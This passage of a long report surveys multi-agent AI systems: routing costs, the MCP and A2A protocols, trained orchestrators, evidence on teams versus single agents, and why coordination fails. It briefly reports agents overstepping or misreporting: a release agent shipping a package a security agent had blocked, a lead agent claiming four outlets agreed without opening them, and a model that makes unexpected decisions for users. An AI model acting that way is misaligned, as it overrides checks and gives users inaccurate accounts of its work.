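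| Strong model for everything | $0 | $400 | $0 | **$400** |
| Perfect routing | $10 | $120 | $0 | **$130** |
| 10% of each kind misrouted, failures caught automatically | $10 | $149 | $0 | **$159** |
| 10% of each kind misrouted, staff repair failures at $15 each | $10 | $141 | $300 | **$451** |

In the third row, an automatic check catches the 20 hard complaints that went to the cheap model, and the strong model redoes them. In the fourth, nobody notices until the customers write back. The routing is equally accurate in both rows, but in the fourth it costs more than having no router. At these prices, 17 unnoticed failures in 1,000 complaints are enough to cancel the savings.

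Sending an easy complaint to the strong model wastes 35 cents, while sending a hard one to the cheap model costs nearly $15 if nobody catches it. When the right choice is uncertain, the router should therefore use the strong model, even though this makes it look less accurate.

### Connecting agents from different makers

An orchestration layer that runs agents and tools from several companies needs common standards for connecting them. The two main ones are the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to other agents.

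Without a standard, a company with four agents and five internal systems could need 20 separate connections. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), each system has one server that all four agents can use. On 28 July 2026, the MCP project released a major revision that removed sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer, which makes it much easier to run many copies for a large fleet of agents. The tool's name is also in a header, outside the request body, so an orchestration layer can block or count calls to the refund tool without reading their contents. For slow jobs, an optional extension lets an agent start a task and check on it later.

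The main MCP software kits get nearly half a billion downloads a month, and Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports fourfold growth this year. Downloads are a poor measure of the number of users, because automated systems often download the same software again with every build.

Google launched A2A in April 2025, and version 1.0 followed in March 2026. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the protocol's four basic objects. An agent card, published at a fixed web address, lists what an agent can do and how to reach it. A task is a piece of work with a status, a message carries the conversation, and an artifact is the finished product.

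Suppose the shop's billing agent needs the customer's bank to confirm the second charge. It reads the bank agent's card and sends that agent a task. The status changes to "working", then to "input required", because the bank's agent needs the transaction number. The billing agent supplies it, the status changes to "completed", and the confirmation arrives as an artifact. The bank's agent probably used MCP to search the bank's records for the charge, but the shop can't see that. A2A is designed to work without access to the other agent's model, tools or memory. This protects the bank's systems, but the shop's trace can't include the steps the bank's agent took.

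In August, A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP (*A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack*, 2026). The foundation counts more than 150 supporting organisations, though some may not use the protocol. One deployment it names is on Huawei phones, where the built-in assistant can pass long-running tasks to agents inside other companies' apps.

### Where the layer runs

Companies that don't want to write the whole layer can choose how much of it to hand over. With OpenAI's Agents SDK, the loop runs inside the company's application, and its server stores the state, runs the tools and decides on approvals. With OpenAI's Agents API, OpenAI runs the loop as a managed service. The SDK would suit a shop that wants to keep control of its refund records, while the API would leave the shop less software to maintain.

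Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore mainly hosts agents. It can run MCP and A2A servers, so agents built with different frameworks can work together. A company that already has a billing agent from one supplier and a coding agent from another might find AgentCore more useful than a new framework.

### Orchestrators that learn by training

In most of these systems, a person writes the instructions for dividing the work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) argued that training would make such instructions unnecessary, just as it had made it unnecessary to tell models to "think step by step". Its example was Claude's Research feature, whose prompt specified the agents' roles and how many to start. Developers can't foresee every task, and an agent that has seen the task can better decide how many helpers it needs. Epoch AI expected that within a year or two, leading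 labs would announce models trained to coordinate.

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a paper from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes Agent Swarm, in which an orchestrator creates sub-agents and runs them in parallel. Moonshot trained the orchestrator by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that earns a high reward. The sub-agents stayed fixed during this training. If the orchestrator and sub-agents had changed at once, it would have been hard to tell whether a failure came from a bad plan or a bad sub-agent.

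The reward had three parts:

reward = λ₁ × (starting sub-agents) + λ₂ × (sub-agents finishing their tasks) + (quality of the final result)

The first part rewards the orchestrator for starting sub-agents, because in training it tends to fall back on doing everything itself. That reward could also encourage it to start useless sub-agents, so the second part rewards finished tasks. Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end only the result counted.

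Moonshot also limited the orchestrator's "critical steps", which measure how long the user has to wait. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's own steps plus those of its slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator uses one step to start three sub-agents that take 10, 12 and 30 steps, the stage has 31 critical steps. Adding ten more short tasks leaves the count at 31, but splitting the longest task into two halves of 15 steps reduces it to 16.

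| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with Agent Swarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find online) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many facts from many sources) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own tests | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the swarm also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. These large gains come from comparing a swarm with a single agent, so they don't isolate the effect of training the orchestrator. The better evidence for that effect is that accuracy and the amount of parallel work both rose during training.

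K2.5's skill at running sub-agents may not transfer well to other setups. In SwarmBench, it ran more sub-agents at once than any other model but came ninth out of ten on average score. Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time while running only a moderate number at once. SwarmBench used a different framework from the one K2.5 trained in, and other companies' models as sub-agents, so the test conditions were far from those of its training. The same would be true at a company that used K2.5 to run models from several makers.

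Few other companies have described such training. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (May 2026) found that K2.5 was the only industrial system in its sample to disclose it. Researchers are trying other designs. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) trains a model with 4 billion parameters to direct several larger ones, which would make the orchestrator itself very cheap to run. *s³* (2026) trains whole teams of agents that message each other and share one reward for the team's success.

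Moonshot has since raised the swarm's maximum from 100 sub-agents to 300, in a version that Moonshot AI's *K2.6 Agent Swarm* dates to April 2026. The current version, described in Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, runs on a model called K3 Swarm and has the same maximum. These maximums don't measure how well the agents work together.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (July 2026) reports that the new model scored 91.2 on BrowseComp, apparently without a swarm. K2.5 scored well below that even with a swarm, so on this test a better model helped more than better orchestration. Moonshot also warns that K3 can be too proactive and may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and recommends stating the model's limits explicitly in its instructions.

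## When do several agents do better than one, and what do they cost?

Several agents tend to do better than one when a job splits into independent parts, and worse when each step depends on the last. They usually cost several times as much. Many comparisons exaggerate the benefit because the team was allowed to use more tokens than the single agent.

### Anthropic's early result

In 2025 Anthropic compared its Research feature with a single agent on the company's own set of research questions. A team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone. One task was to name all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team found the answers by dividing the search between sub-agents, while the single agent failed after searching for one thing at a time.

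The 90.2% is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the two scores behind it. It could be a rise from 20% to 38% or from 50% to 95%.

In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. By those averages, a multi-agent system uses nearly 4 times as many tokens as a single agent. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens to solve the problem.

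Anthropic also analysed scores on BrowseComp, the test of finding obscure facts online. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in scores, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. The 90.2% gain comes from a different test, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to it. Nobody can calculate from the two figures how much of the gain a single agent would have achieved with the same budget.

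### Why a fair test gives both sides the same budget

Suppose a model gets 60% of yes-or-no questions right. If five copies answer separately and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right about 68% of the time. If five agents instead discuss each question and get 66% right, they do better than the single agent by six points, but the discussion has made them less accurate than a simple vote.

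*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) re-examined nine published studies and found this pattern. One of the studies tested debate on 14 combinations of model and benchmark. On average, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time and a debate between five agents 71.5%, but a majority vote on the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. Across the nine studies, a multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons where the same model had also been sampled several times and its answers put to a vote. In 53 of them, the multi-agent system's advantage disappeared or reversed when it was compared with the vote instead.

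A debate also costs more than the number of agents suggests, because the agents read each other's messages. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for the number of single answers that would cost the same:

*k* = *KT* + (*T* − 1) × *K*(*K* − 1) × *r*

Here *K* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of rounds, and *r* is the answer's share of the tokens in one call. With five agents, two rounds and answers as long as the question, the total is 10 + 10 = 20. The fair comparison for this debate is therefore a single model that answers 20 times.

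A comparison between a single agent and a team can be useful even if their resources don't match exactly. If the single agent does as well as the team while using no more resources, coordination didn't help. A better result from the team is evidence for coordination only if the single agent had at least as many resources available.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compared a single agent with five multi-agent designs on questions that require combining several facts. Each system had the same budget of thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0%, a debate 38.0% and a chain of agents 37.6%.

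Tran and Kiela also explain why a team might do worse. An agent can only write a message from what is in its context window, so the message can't contain more information about the answer than the window does. A single agent with the whole context could write the same message for itself and then do whatever the recipient would have done, so in theory it can always do at least as well as the team.

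The argument assumes that the single agent uses its context perfectly, which real models don't do. Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when the context is long or full of distractions. Their questions were short and the agents had no tools, so the tests put little strain on one context window.

### What 260 experiments found

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested longer jobs in which agents have to use tools and react to the results. The latest version covers 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Older figures also circulate because Kim and Liu (2026), under the same title, publicised an earlier version with 180 combinations.

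The nine models come from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the strongest are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each ran alone and in four kinds of team, with the same prompts and tools:

- In an independent team, the agents work separately and another step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- In a decentralised team, the agents debate with each other until they agree.
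- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and some direct messages between agents.

The table gives the share of tasks that one agent solved, and how much higher or lower each team's score was relative to it.

| Benchmark | One agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Finance Agent (a junior analyst's work) | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding information on websites) | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
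| Workbench (common office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% | +5.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% | −5.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% | −41.5% |

On Finance Agent, the centralised team solved 63.1% of the tasks, a gain of 28 percentage points. The work divides naturally, since one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third examines the effect on the business. An orchestrator then combines their findings.

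PlanCraft tasks don't divide this way. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks of stone onto a grid and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the inventory and a third craft the wall. The look-up took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent was necessary. The hybrid team did best of the teams on PlanCraft, but still scored 39.1% below the single agent.

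On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, agents carry out technical tasks by typing commands. The single agent solved 34.4% of them. Independent teams did 1.7% better and centralised teams 19.2% worse. Kim and colleagues used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and design on Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50 to 100 on the other benchmarks, so each combination's score has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. Averaging over eight models reduces this error, but small differences on these two benchmarks are still weak evidence that one design is better than another.

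#### Overhead and errors

Kim and colleagues measure overhead by how many more turns a team takes than a single agent. It was 58% for independent teams, 263% for decentralised, 285% for centralised and 515% for hybrid. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average and a hybrid team 44.3. If both had the reported average of 4,800 tokens, the single agent would have about 670 tokens per turn and the hybrid team about 110. Kim and colleagues conclude that on a fixed token budget, each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team grows beyond three or four agents.

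But the token budgets were probably not equal. Kim and colleagues report that a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a centralised team. The two had almost the same average success rate, so the centralised team must have used about three times as many tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes the study as roughly matching the maximum number of steps. So some of the gain on Finance Agent could have come from extra tokens. The losses on PlanCraft are more convincing, because the teams did much worse even though extra tokens would have helped them.

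The study's measure of error amplification estimates how much extra work coordination failures create, based on the tokens in each trace. It is 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. This doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The independent teams were also an unusually weak design, because they had no step for comparing answers or voting.

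#### A rule for choosing a design

Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a system's score from the model's ability, the number of tools, the single agent's score and several measures of coordination. In the formula, the benefit of adding agents shrinks as the single agent gets better, and reaches zero when the single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. Above that level, the overhead outweighs the remaining room for improvement.

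The formula picked the best of five designs in 87% of the cases that Kim and colleagues had held back from the fitting, compared with 20% for choosing at random. However, those cases came from the same benchmarks as the fitting data, and the formula predicted actual scores poorly on a benchmark that was not used in the fitting.

The 45% threshold is a rough guide at best. On Workbench, a single agent solved 62.9% of tasks, and a decentralised team still did better. On Terminal-Bench, the single agent was well below the threshold, but the centralised team did worse than the single agent. Kim and colleagues call the threshold their most robust finding, but the term that produces it was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for having only six benchmarks.

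It makes sense to test one agent on a sample of real tasks before building a team, because if it already solves most of them, extra agents can add little.

Kim and colleagues also mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus. In centralised teams, strong sub-agents helped more than a strong orchestrator. The result comes from only one benchmark, but it is a reason to test the popular combination of an expensive planner and cheap workers before relying on it.

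### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a search for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, a computer each and a shared forum. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were new and real. For comparison, independent agents searched assigned parts of the code, mostly the core of each project. Both groups used the model Claude Mythos Preview.

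| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---:|---:|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws in the core code, per million tokens | About 5 | 3.2 |

Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw within the core directories where the independent agents had to search. The first three rows make coordination look about three times as efficient, but roughly half of the 266 flaws were outside those directories. A difference between about 5 and 3.2 is weak evidence with only one result for each method.

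The likely explanation is that both groups had the same model reading the same code, and the forum didn't make an agent much better at recognising a flaw. The coordinating agents gained mainly from being free to look wherever flaws seemed easiest to find. Independent agents might have gained as much from the same freedom.

The coordinating agents found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found. If those 21 were typical of the flaws in the core code, the larger, coordinating group found only about 57% of all the flaws there, even after using 27 million tokens. A company that wants thorough coverage could use both methods, because assigned searches reach places that a free search misses.

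The two groups differed in size, freedom, communication and budget, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of coordination. Isolating it would require a comparison group of 45 agents with the same freedom and the same 27 million tokens but no forum. Anthropic saw the coordinating agents build tools and specialise in particular kinds of flaw, and it predicts that groups like this will eventually beat uncoordinated searches.

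The choice of model also made a large difference. Coordinating agents running on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws. The job also suits teams, because an agent that misses a flaw doesn't spoil the others' work. Anthropic's agents did much worse when they had to build one program together.

### The case for a single agent

Yan (2025) argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that most developers should avoid teams of agents. Yan works at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. In Yan's example, a lead agent has to copy the simple game Flappy Bird, so it assigns the background to one sub-agent and the bird to another. The first misunderstands and makes something that looks like Super Mario Bros., the second makes a bird that moves wrongly, and the lead has to combine the two.

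Giving both sub-agents the original request would prevent some of this, but their styles could still clash because neither has access to the other's work. Yan argues that every action contains decisions nobody wrote down. The safest design is a single agent that does everything in order and has access to all its earlier decisions. If the history gets too long, another model can compress it.

Neubig made a similar case in *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* (2024), based on work on OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Fixed roles fail when the problem doesn't fit them. For example, an agent assigned only to verify a repair may need to find the faulty file but lack the tools. Each extra agent also adds a prompt to maintain. Neubig proposed giving one agent all the tools and combining all the prompts. Separate agents would still make sense when one has access to private information or when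 they act for different people.

Merging several agents' prompts into one can increase the number of input tokens used. In *A Hybrid Agentic AI Framework for Intelligent Supply Chain Analytics* (2026), the single agent used roughly four times as many input tokens as the team because every request included the instructions for every role. Accuracy was similar. With GPT-4.1, the single agent scored 65.5% and the team 66.1%. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, the single agent scored 93.2% and the team 90.4%.

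A newer method avoids much of this cost by having one main agent load skills, or packaged instructions, only when it needs them and search for tools instead of keeping every tool description in its context window. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) explains when to merge sub-agents back into such an agent. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026) reports that this kind of agent often did better in Anthropic's customer projects than either one enormous prompt or a team of agents. It was usually also cheaper and faster, and one customer measured about double the speed. Anthropic doesn't name the customers, and a few successful projects can't show how often the change helps.

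KIberblick also describes companies whose agents mirror the organisation chart, with separate agents for invoices, shipping and returns, each from a different department. Each department tests its own agent, but nobody measures the final result. Such a company should remove one sub-agent at a time and test the whole job after each removal, because otherwise it could lose a useful specialist without noticing.

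### The case for several agents

Yan has since changed position on part of this. Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reports that teams of agents now work at Cognition if only one agent writes the code and the others advise or check its work. A separate review agent finds an average of two bugs in each set of changes, even when Devin wrote the code, and about 58% of the bugs are severe. The reviewer works best when it has seen none of the coding agent's context. This is an exception to Yan's earlier advice to share everything, and it supports Anthropic's preference for reviewers with a fresh context.

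Cognition also uses a manager agent to orchestrate large jobs. Yan still regards free-form networks of negotiating agents as "mostly a distraction". Cognition sells these tools, and Yan does not compare them with a single agent on the same budget.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that the proofs in favour of a single agent assume its accuracy at each step doesn't depend on how full its context window is. Researchers have also proved that a team's relative advantage can grow without limit as a task gets deeper (roughly, as it needs a longer chain of steps). Another group completed a million-step task without an error by splitting it into single steps. An agent that gets 99.99% of steps right would make about 100 mistakes in a task that long.

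This seems to conflict with the PlanCraft results, where dividing a sequence of steps among agents badly hurt performance. The difference is probably in what each agent needs to know. A fresh agent can do a step without the earlier history if a few lines describe the step completely. But when a step depends on many earlier choices, the description will either leave something out or grow as long as the history.

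Controlled tests on late-2026 models are scarce. In November, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that debate with an open-weight model scored 1.5 points lower than voting when both used the same number of tokens. Anthropic divided the facts needed for a decision among four agents and let them discuss it. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups on other Claude models did so 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. So if the material fits in one context window, it is usually better to keep it there.

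Nobody seems to have compared a single agent with a team on an equal budget, using the newest models on long tasks with tools. The result is hard to predict because better models leave less room for a team to improve on one agent, but they may also lose less information when they communicate.

### When to pay for more agents

Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* estimates that teams of agents use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. It describes developers who spent months building an elaborate multi-agent system, then found that better instructions for one agent worked as well. Extra agents are most likely to be worthwhile when the work meets the following conditions.

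The parts should be separable. One test is whether someone could write the instructions for each part before seeing the others' results. Separate agents can search an online shop's payment records and its checkout code, but two agents changing how the checkout page connects to the payment server would have to keep consulting each other. Anthropic advises dividing work by what an agent needs to know, so the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests. When Anthropic tried separate agents for planning, coding, testing and reviewing, the agents used more tokens on coordination than on the work.

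A team can also help when there is too much material for one agent's context. Anthropic suggests a sub-agent for a search that returns more than 1,000 tokens, most of them irrelevant to the main task. An agent that struggles to choose among 15 or 20 tools may need only tool search, not a team. Tool search can cut token use by up to 85%.

Checking is the main exception to the rule about dividing work. A checker needs the finished product and a clear standard, but it doesn't need to know how another agent made the product. A checker's typical mistake is to run one or two tests and declare success, so its instructions should require the full set.

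Speed is a less reliable reason to use several agents. Anthropic warns that teams of agents often take longer overall than a single agent because they do much more work, although parallel searches sped up its own Research feature.

Finally, the result has to be worth the cost. Suppose a shop can use one agent, which costs $0.40 per job and solves 60 out of 100 jobs, or a team of agents, which solves 75. The shop pays staff $15 to repair each failure.

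| Team's token use | Extra cost per 100 jobs | Cost of each extra success |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 times | $80 | $5.33 |
| 5 times | $160 | $10.67 |
| 10 times | $360 | $24.00 |

The team is cheaper than staff repairs at three or five times the tokens, but not at ten. The shop should also compare the team with a second attempt by the same agent. If an automatic test can identify the 40 failures, the shop can rerun the agent on just those tasks for $16. Even if the rerun solves only ten of them, each extra success costs $1.60.

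## Why does coordination between agents break down?

Suppose several agents try to fix a double-charging bug in an online shop. Each does its part competently, but the fix still fails. The agent that changed the payment function may not have had another agent's information that the refund system uses it. Two agents may have rewritten the same file in incompatible ways. Or each agent may have left the final tests for another to run. These failures need different remedies, and experiments from 2026 provide evidence about each.

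### When information doesn't reach the agent that needs it

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when no agent has all the information. It used 30 tasks with exact answers and divided the data for each task equally among 2 to 100 agents. The agents decided what to share and when. They could only communicate, wait or submit an answer, so they couldn't run a program to do the calculation.

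The tasks have three levels of difficulty. At the easiest, such as finding the largest number in a list divided among the agents, each agent can report one result and a single agent can combine the results. At the middle level, such as computing a running total, each agent mainly needs results from its neighbours. At the hardest, such as sorting the whole list, any agent may need data from any other.

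Liu and colleagues compare each team with a single agent that has all the data:

relative coordination cost = 1 − SR(*k*) / SR(1)

On the hardest tasks, a single agent running the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B succeeded 80% of the time. When the data was divided between two agents, the success rate, meaning the share of agents that submitted the right answer, fell to 41%. This is a relative drop of about 49% (1 − 41/80).

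| Tasks | Agents | One agent with all the data | Team | Relative coordination cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easiest | 2 | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15.2% |
| Middle | 2 | 90.0% | 62.0% | 31.1% |
| Hardest | 2 | 80.0% | 41.0% | 48.8% |
| Easiest | 50 | 33.3% | 18.0% | 45.9% |
| Middle | 50 | 30.0% | 6.0% | 80.0% |
| Hardest | 50 | 26.7% | 0.0% | 100% |

Two agents succeeded 15% to 49% less often than a single agent, and 50 agents succeeded 80% to 100% less often on the two harder levels. Task difficulty can't explain these losses, because the single agent was given the same kind of task, with the same model and amount of data.

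The single-agent control also accounts for the growing amount of data. Fifty agents hold 25 times as much data as two, and this increase alone reduced the single agent's success rate on the hardest tasks from 80% to 26.7%. The 100% loss is therefore a drop from 26.7% to zero.

Real products may lose less than this, because Silo-Bench requires every agent to submit the answer, whereas a shop needs only one correct reply. Liu and colleagues also tested only three open-weight models and ran each configuration once.

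*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on 11 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two copies of a model each got half of a puzzle and talked until they had an answer, while a single copy got the whole puzzle and one chance to revise its answer. Pairs solved fewer puzzles than single copies. The loss was smaller for more capable models but didn't disappear, and the weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success.

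A weak partner also held back a strong one. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93 out of 1, two copies of the much weaker GPT-4.1-nano scored 0.35, and a mixed pair scored 0.71 or 0.76, depending on which model went first.

Sun and colleagues found four habits that were more common in failed conversations. The agents stated facts that neither half of the puzzle supported, didn't ask for facts they lacked, didn't combine the two halves before answering, or accepted their partner's answer without working it out again. Adding an instruction against each habit recovered about 38% of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 points. So at least part of the problem is how the agents converse, which a developer can improve without changing the model. But the puzzles were artificial, and the instructions may help less in a long coding job.

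Newer models still fail to ask for information in more realistic work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with models such as Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each agent worked for a different person or organisation and had private documents. Lead agents could look up the others in a directory, but often contacted none of them. Whether they contacted anyone depended mostly on whether the task's wording pointed to the agent with the missing documents. In one antitrust case, the final report listed an expert's report and a spreadsheet as "not provided", although agents the lead had never contacted held both.

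In Silo-Bench, by contrast, the agents communicated readily, perhaps partly because they were told that no single agent had enough information. A developer can put a similar instruction in a delegation prompt by naming the agent that has the payment records and requiring the recipient to consult it.

### When agents make conflicting changes

Anthropic tested how well agents build software together by asking groups of 10 to 80 agents to create a browser-based text fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository for 12 hours. Unlike the agents that searched for security flaws, these agents had to fit their changes into one program.

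Anthropic used two measures of coordination. The first is the fraction of pull requests that the group merged into the main program.

The second measure, code sharing, is the average proportion of an agent's files that other agents wrote. Anthropic weights each file by the share the agent wrote. If an agent wrote 90% of one file and 20% of another, other agents wrote 10% and 80%, so the agent's score is (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.9 + 0.2), or about 0.23. A score of zero means that the agent never shared a file, and a score near one means that it mostly made small additions to files written by others.

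Groups running on the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but left most of their changes unmerged. Their pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. With 80 agents, the two groups opened 876 and 980 pull requests and completed few of them. The merged fraction fell steeply as these groups grew.

Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their pull requests by hardly working together. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in its own files, so there was little to conflict with. Keeping to separate files prevents overwriting, but agents can still make incompatible assumptions. For example, the checkout page could send a payment number in one format while the server requires another, and both pull requests would merge without a conflict.

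Only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with relatively high code sharing. Code sharing was still low for every model, so Sonnet 5's result is some evidence that agents can share files, but weaker evidence that they now do so routinely.

All the games were poor. They ran at speeds unsuited to people, had confusing interfaces, and were very hard to learn. The merge rate is therefore not a good guide to the games' quality. Anthropic attributes the results to the models' poor taste in games and their need for human direction. It didn't report a game built by a single agent, so the experiment can't show how much of the poor quality came from coordination.

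Anthropic also tried three ways of organising the groups, but the choice made little difference. In one prompt it told the agents to form teams, in another it specified the types of team, such as programmers and play testers, and in a third it made one agent the CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it.

Job titles may be too vague to change how agents work. *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) reports that calling an agent a data scientist or an engineer barely changed its results on data-analysis tasks. Giving it an expert's procedure raised its score on one of the tasks from about 65 to 95 out of 100. These tests used single agents on an old model, GPT-4o-mini, so they only suggest an explanation for what happened in the game groups. A shop could still write down who must approve a change to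 the payment format, and when, instead of just appointing a lead agent.

### When nobody checks the work or ends it

Agents can fail because they stop at the wrong time, even when they have the right information and avoid conflicts. Liu and colleagues classified about 300 Silo-Bench runs, of which about half succeeded. In 37.2% of the runs, an agent submitted an answer before hearing from enough of the others. In 29.9%, the agents submitted different answers, and in 28.6%, an agent received all the data but calculated the wrong answer. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

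In one run with 100 agents, an agent submitted after contacting only 28 of them and answered 208 instead of 114. An early submission can also hurt the others, because an agent that has submitted receives no more messages and can't help resolve a disagreement. In another run, 86 of 100 agents agreed on an answer, while the other 14 submitted 11 different ones.

Agents tried to check their work in over 95% of runs, whether or not the run succeeded, so a general instruction to check the answer is unlikely to help much. A condition that ordinary software can test is more promising. For example, the orchestration layer could reject a final answer until all the required agents have reported, then request a recalculation if their answers differ. This wouldn't catch a mistake that every agent makes, but it would prevent the 28-out-of-100 case.

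The newer models that Shekkizhar and colleagues studied also stopped too early. Lead agents often submitted the final document while still waiting for replies, and this became more common as teams grew. Some made the opposite mistake and kept asking for material after another agent had reported it unavailable. A few teams got caught in loops of questions and never submitted anything.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent checking another agent's factual claim against its source. One lead agent accepted website text that another agent had quoted, then reported that four outlets agreed, without opening any of them. Agents sometimes repeated a calculation, but checks against the original source happened only when the system enforced them.

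A check must also be able to stop the work. In one software-release scenario, a security agent marked a malicious package "BLOCK", but the agent responsible for the release shipped it anyway. Nothing in the system made the release depend on the warning. A team can avoid this by having its release software reject any change that lacks the security agent's approval.

These findings rely partly on AI agents' labels of the traces. People checked the most important labels, but the labelling agents may have missed some failures, or some cases where an agent did verify a claim. Shekkizhar and colleagues identify which failures occur but don't estimate how often they occur.

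### Why larger groups need more structure

In a group of *n* agents, each agent can communicate with *n* − 1 others. Multiplying *n* by *n* − 1 counts every pair twice, so the number of possible links is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. If the agents communicate only through a coordinator that belongs to the group, there are *n* − 1 links.

| Agents | Links if everyone can talk to everyone | Links through a coordinator |
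|---:|---:|---:|
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 8 | 28 | 7 |
| 32 | 496 | 31 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |

Doubling a large group roughly quadruples the possible links in the first design but only doubles them in the second. Agents may not use every link, however, so the actual communication load depends on how many messages they send and how long those messages are.

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) measured token use in groups of 1 to 32 agents working on eight web applications, such as a library system and a ticket-booking site. All groups used the same model and the same four job roles. Tokens per agent fell until groups reached around eight agents, or six for ticket booking, and then rose.

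Eight isn't necessarily the best team size, because total token use can rise even as the average per agent falls. If four agents use 100,000 tokens on a job and eight use 160,000, the average drops from 25,000 to 20,000 tokens per agent, but the job costs 60% more. Total token use kept rising with the number of agents in all eight tasks, and this part of the study didn't measure the quality of the applications. A larger team would have to produce better or faster work to justify the extra cost.

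Wu and colleagues then designed a "surgical team" in which a coordinator divides the work, passes on results and combines the parts. Specialists contact each other directly only when their tasks depend on each other. On five web applications, this team completed 84% of the required functions, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older framework that gives agents fixed company roles. But the surgical team also used about four times as many tokens and took nearly six times as long, so its structure may not explain the gain.

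The comparison with Claude Code is closer, with the surgical team completing 85.7% of the functions and Claude Code 82.0%, using almost the same number of tokens. The team took 215 seconds on average against Claude Code's 160, though most of that difference came from one of the five tasks. With so few tasks, the team's higher completion rate is weak evidence of better quality.

#### Some tasks need more links than others

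Orogat and colleagues tested different communication structures in groups of 4 to 100 agents, keeping the model fixed. Agents could message only those they were linked to. In the colouring task, each agent had to choose a different colour from its neighbours, much as agents working on related code have to avoid clashing changes. In the consensus task, the whole group had to agree on one value.

The table gives the results for 100 agents. In a small-world network, most links are local, with a few shortcuts. In a scale-free network, a few agents have many links. A Delaunay network links agents to those nearby, as on a map.

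| Structure | Colouring score | Consensus reached? | Rounds for consensus | Tokens for consensus |
|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
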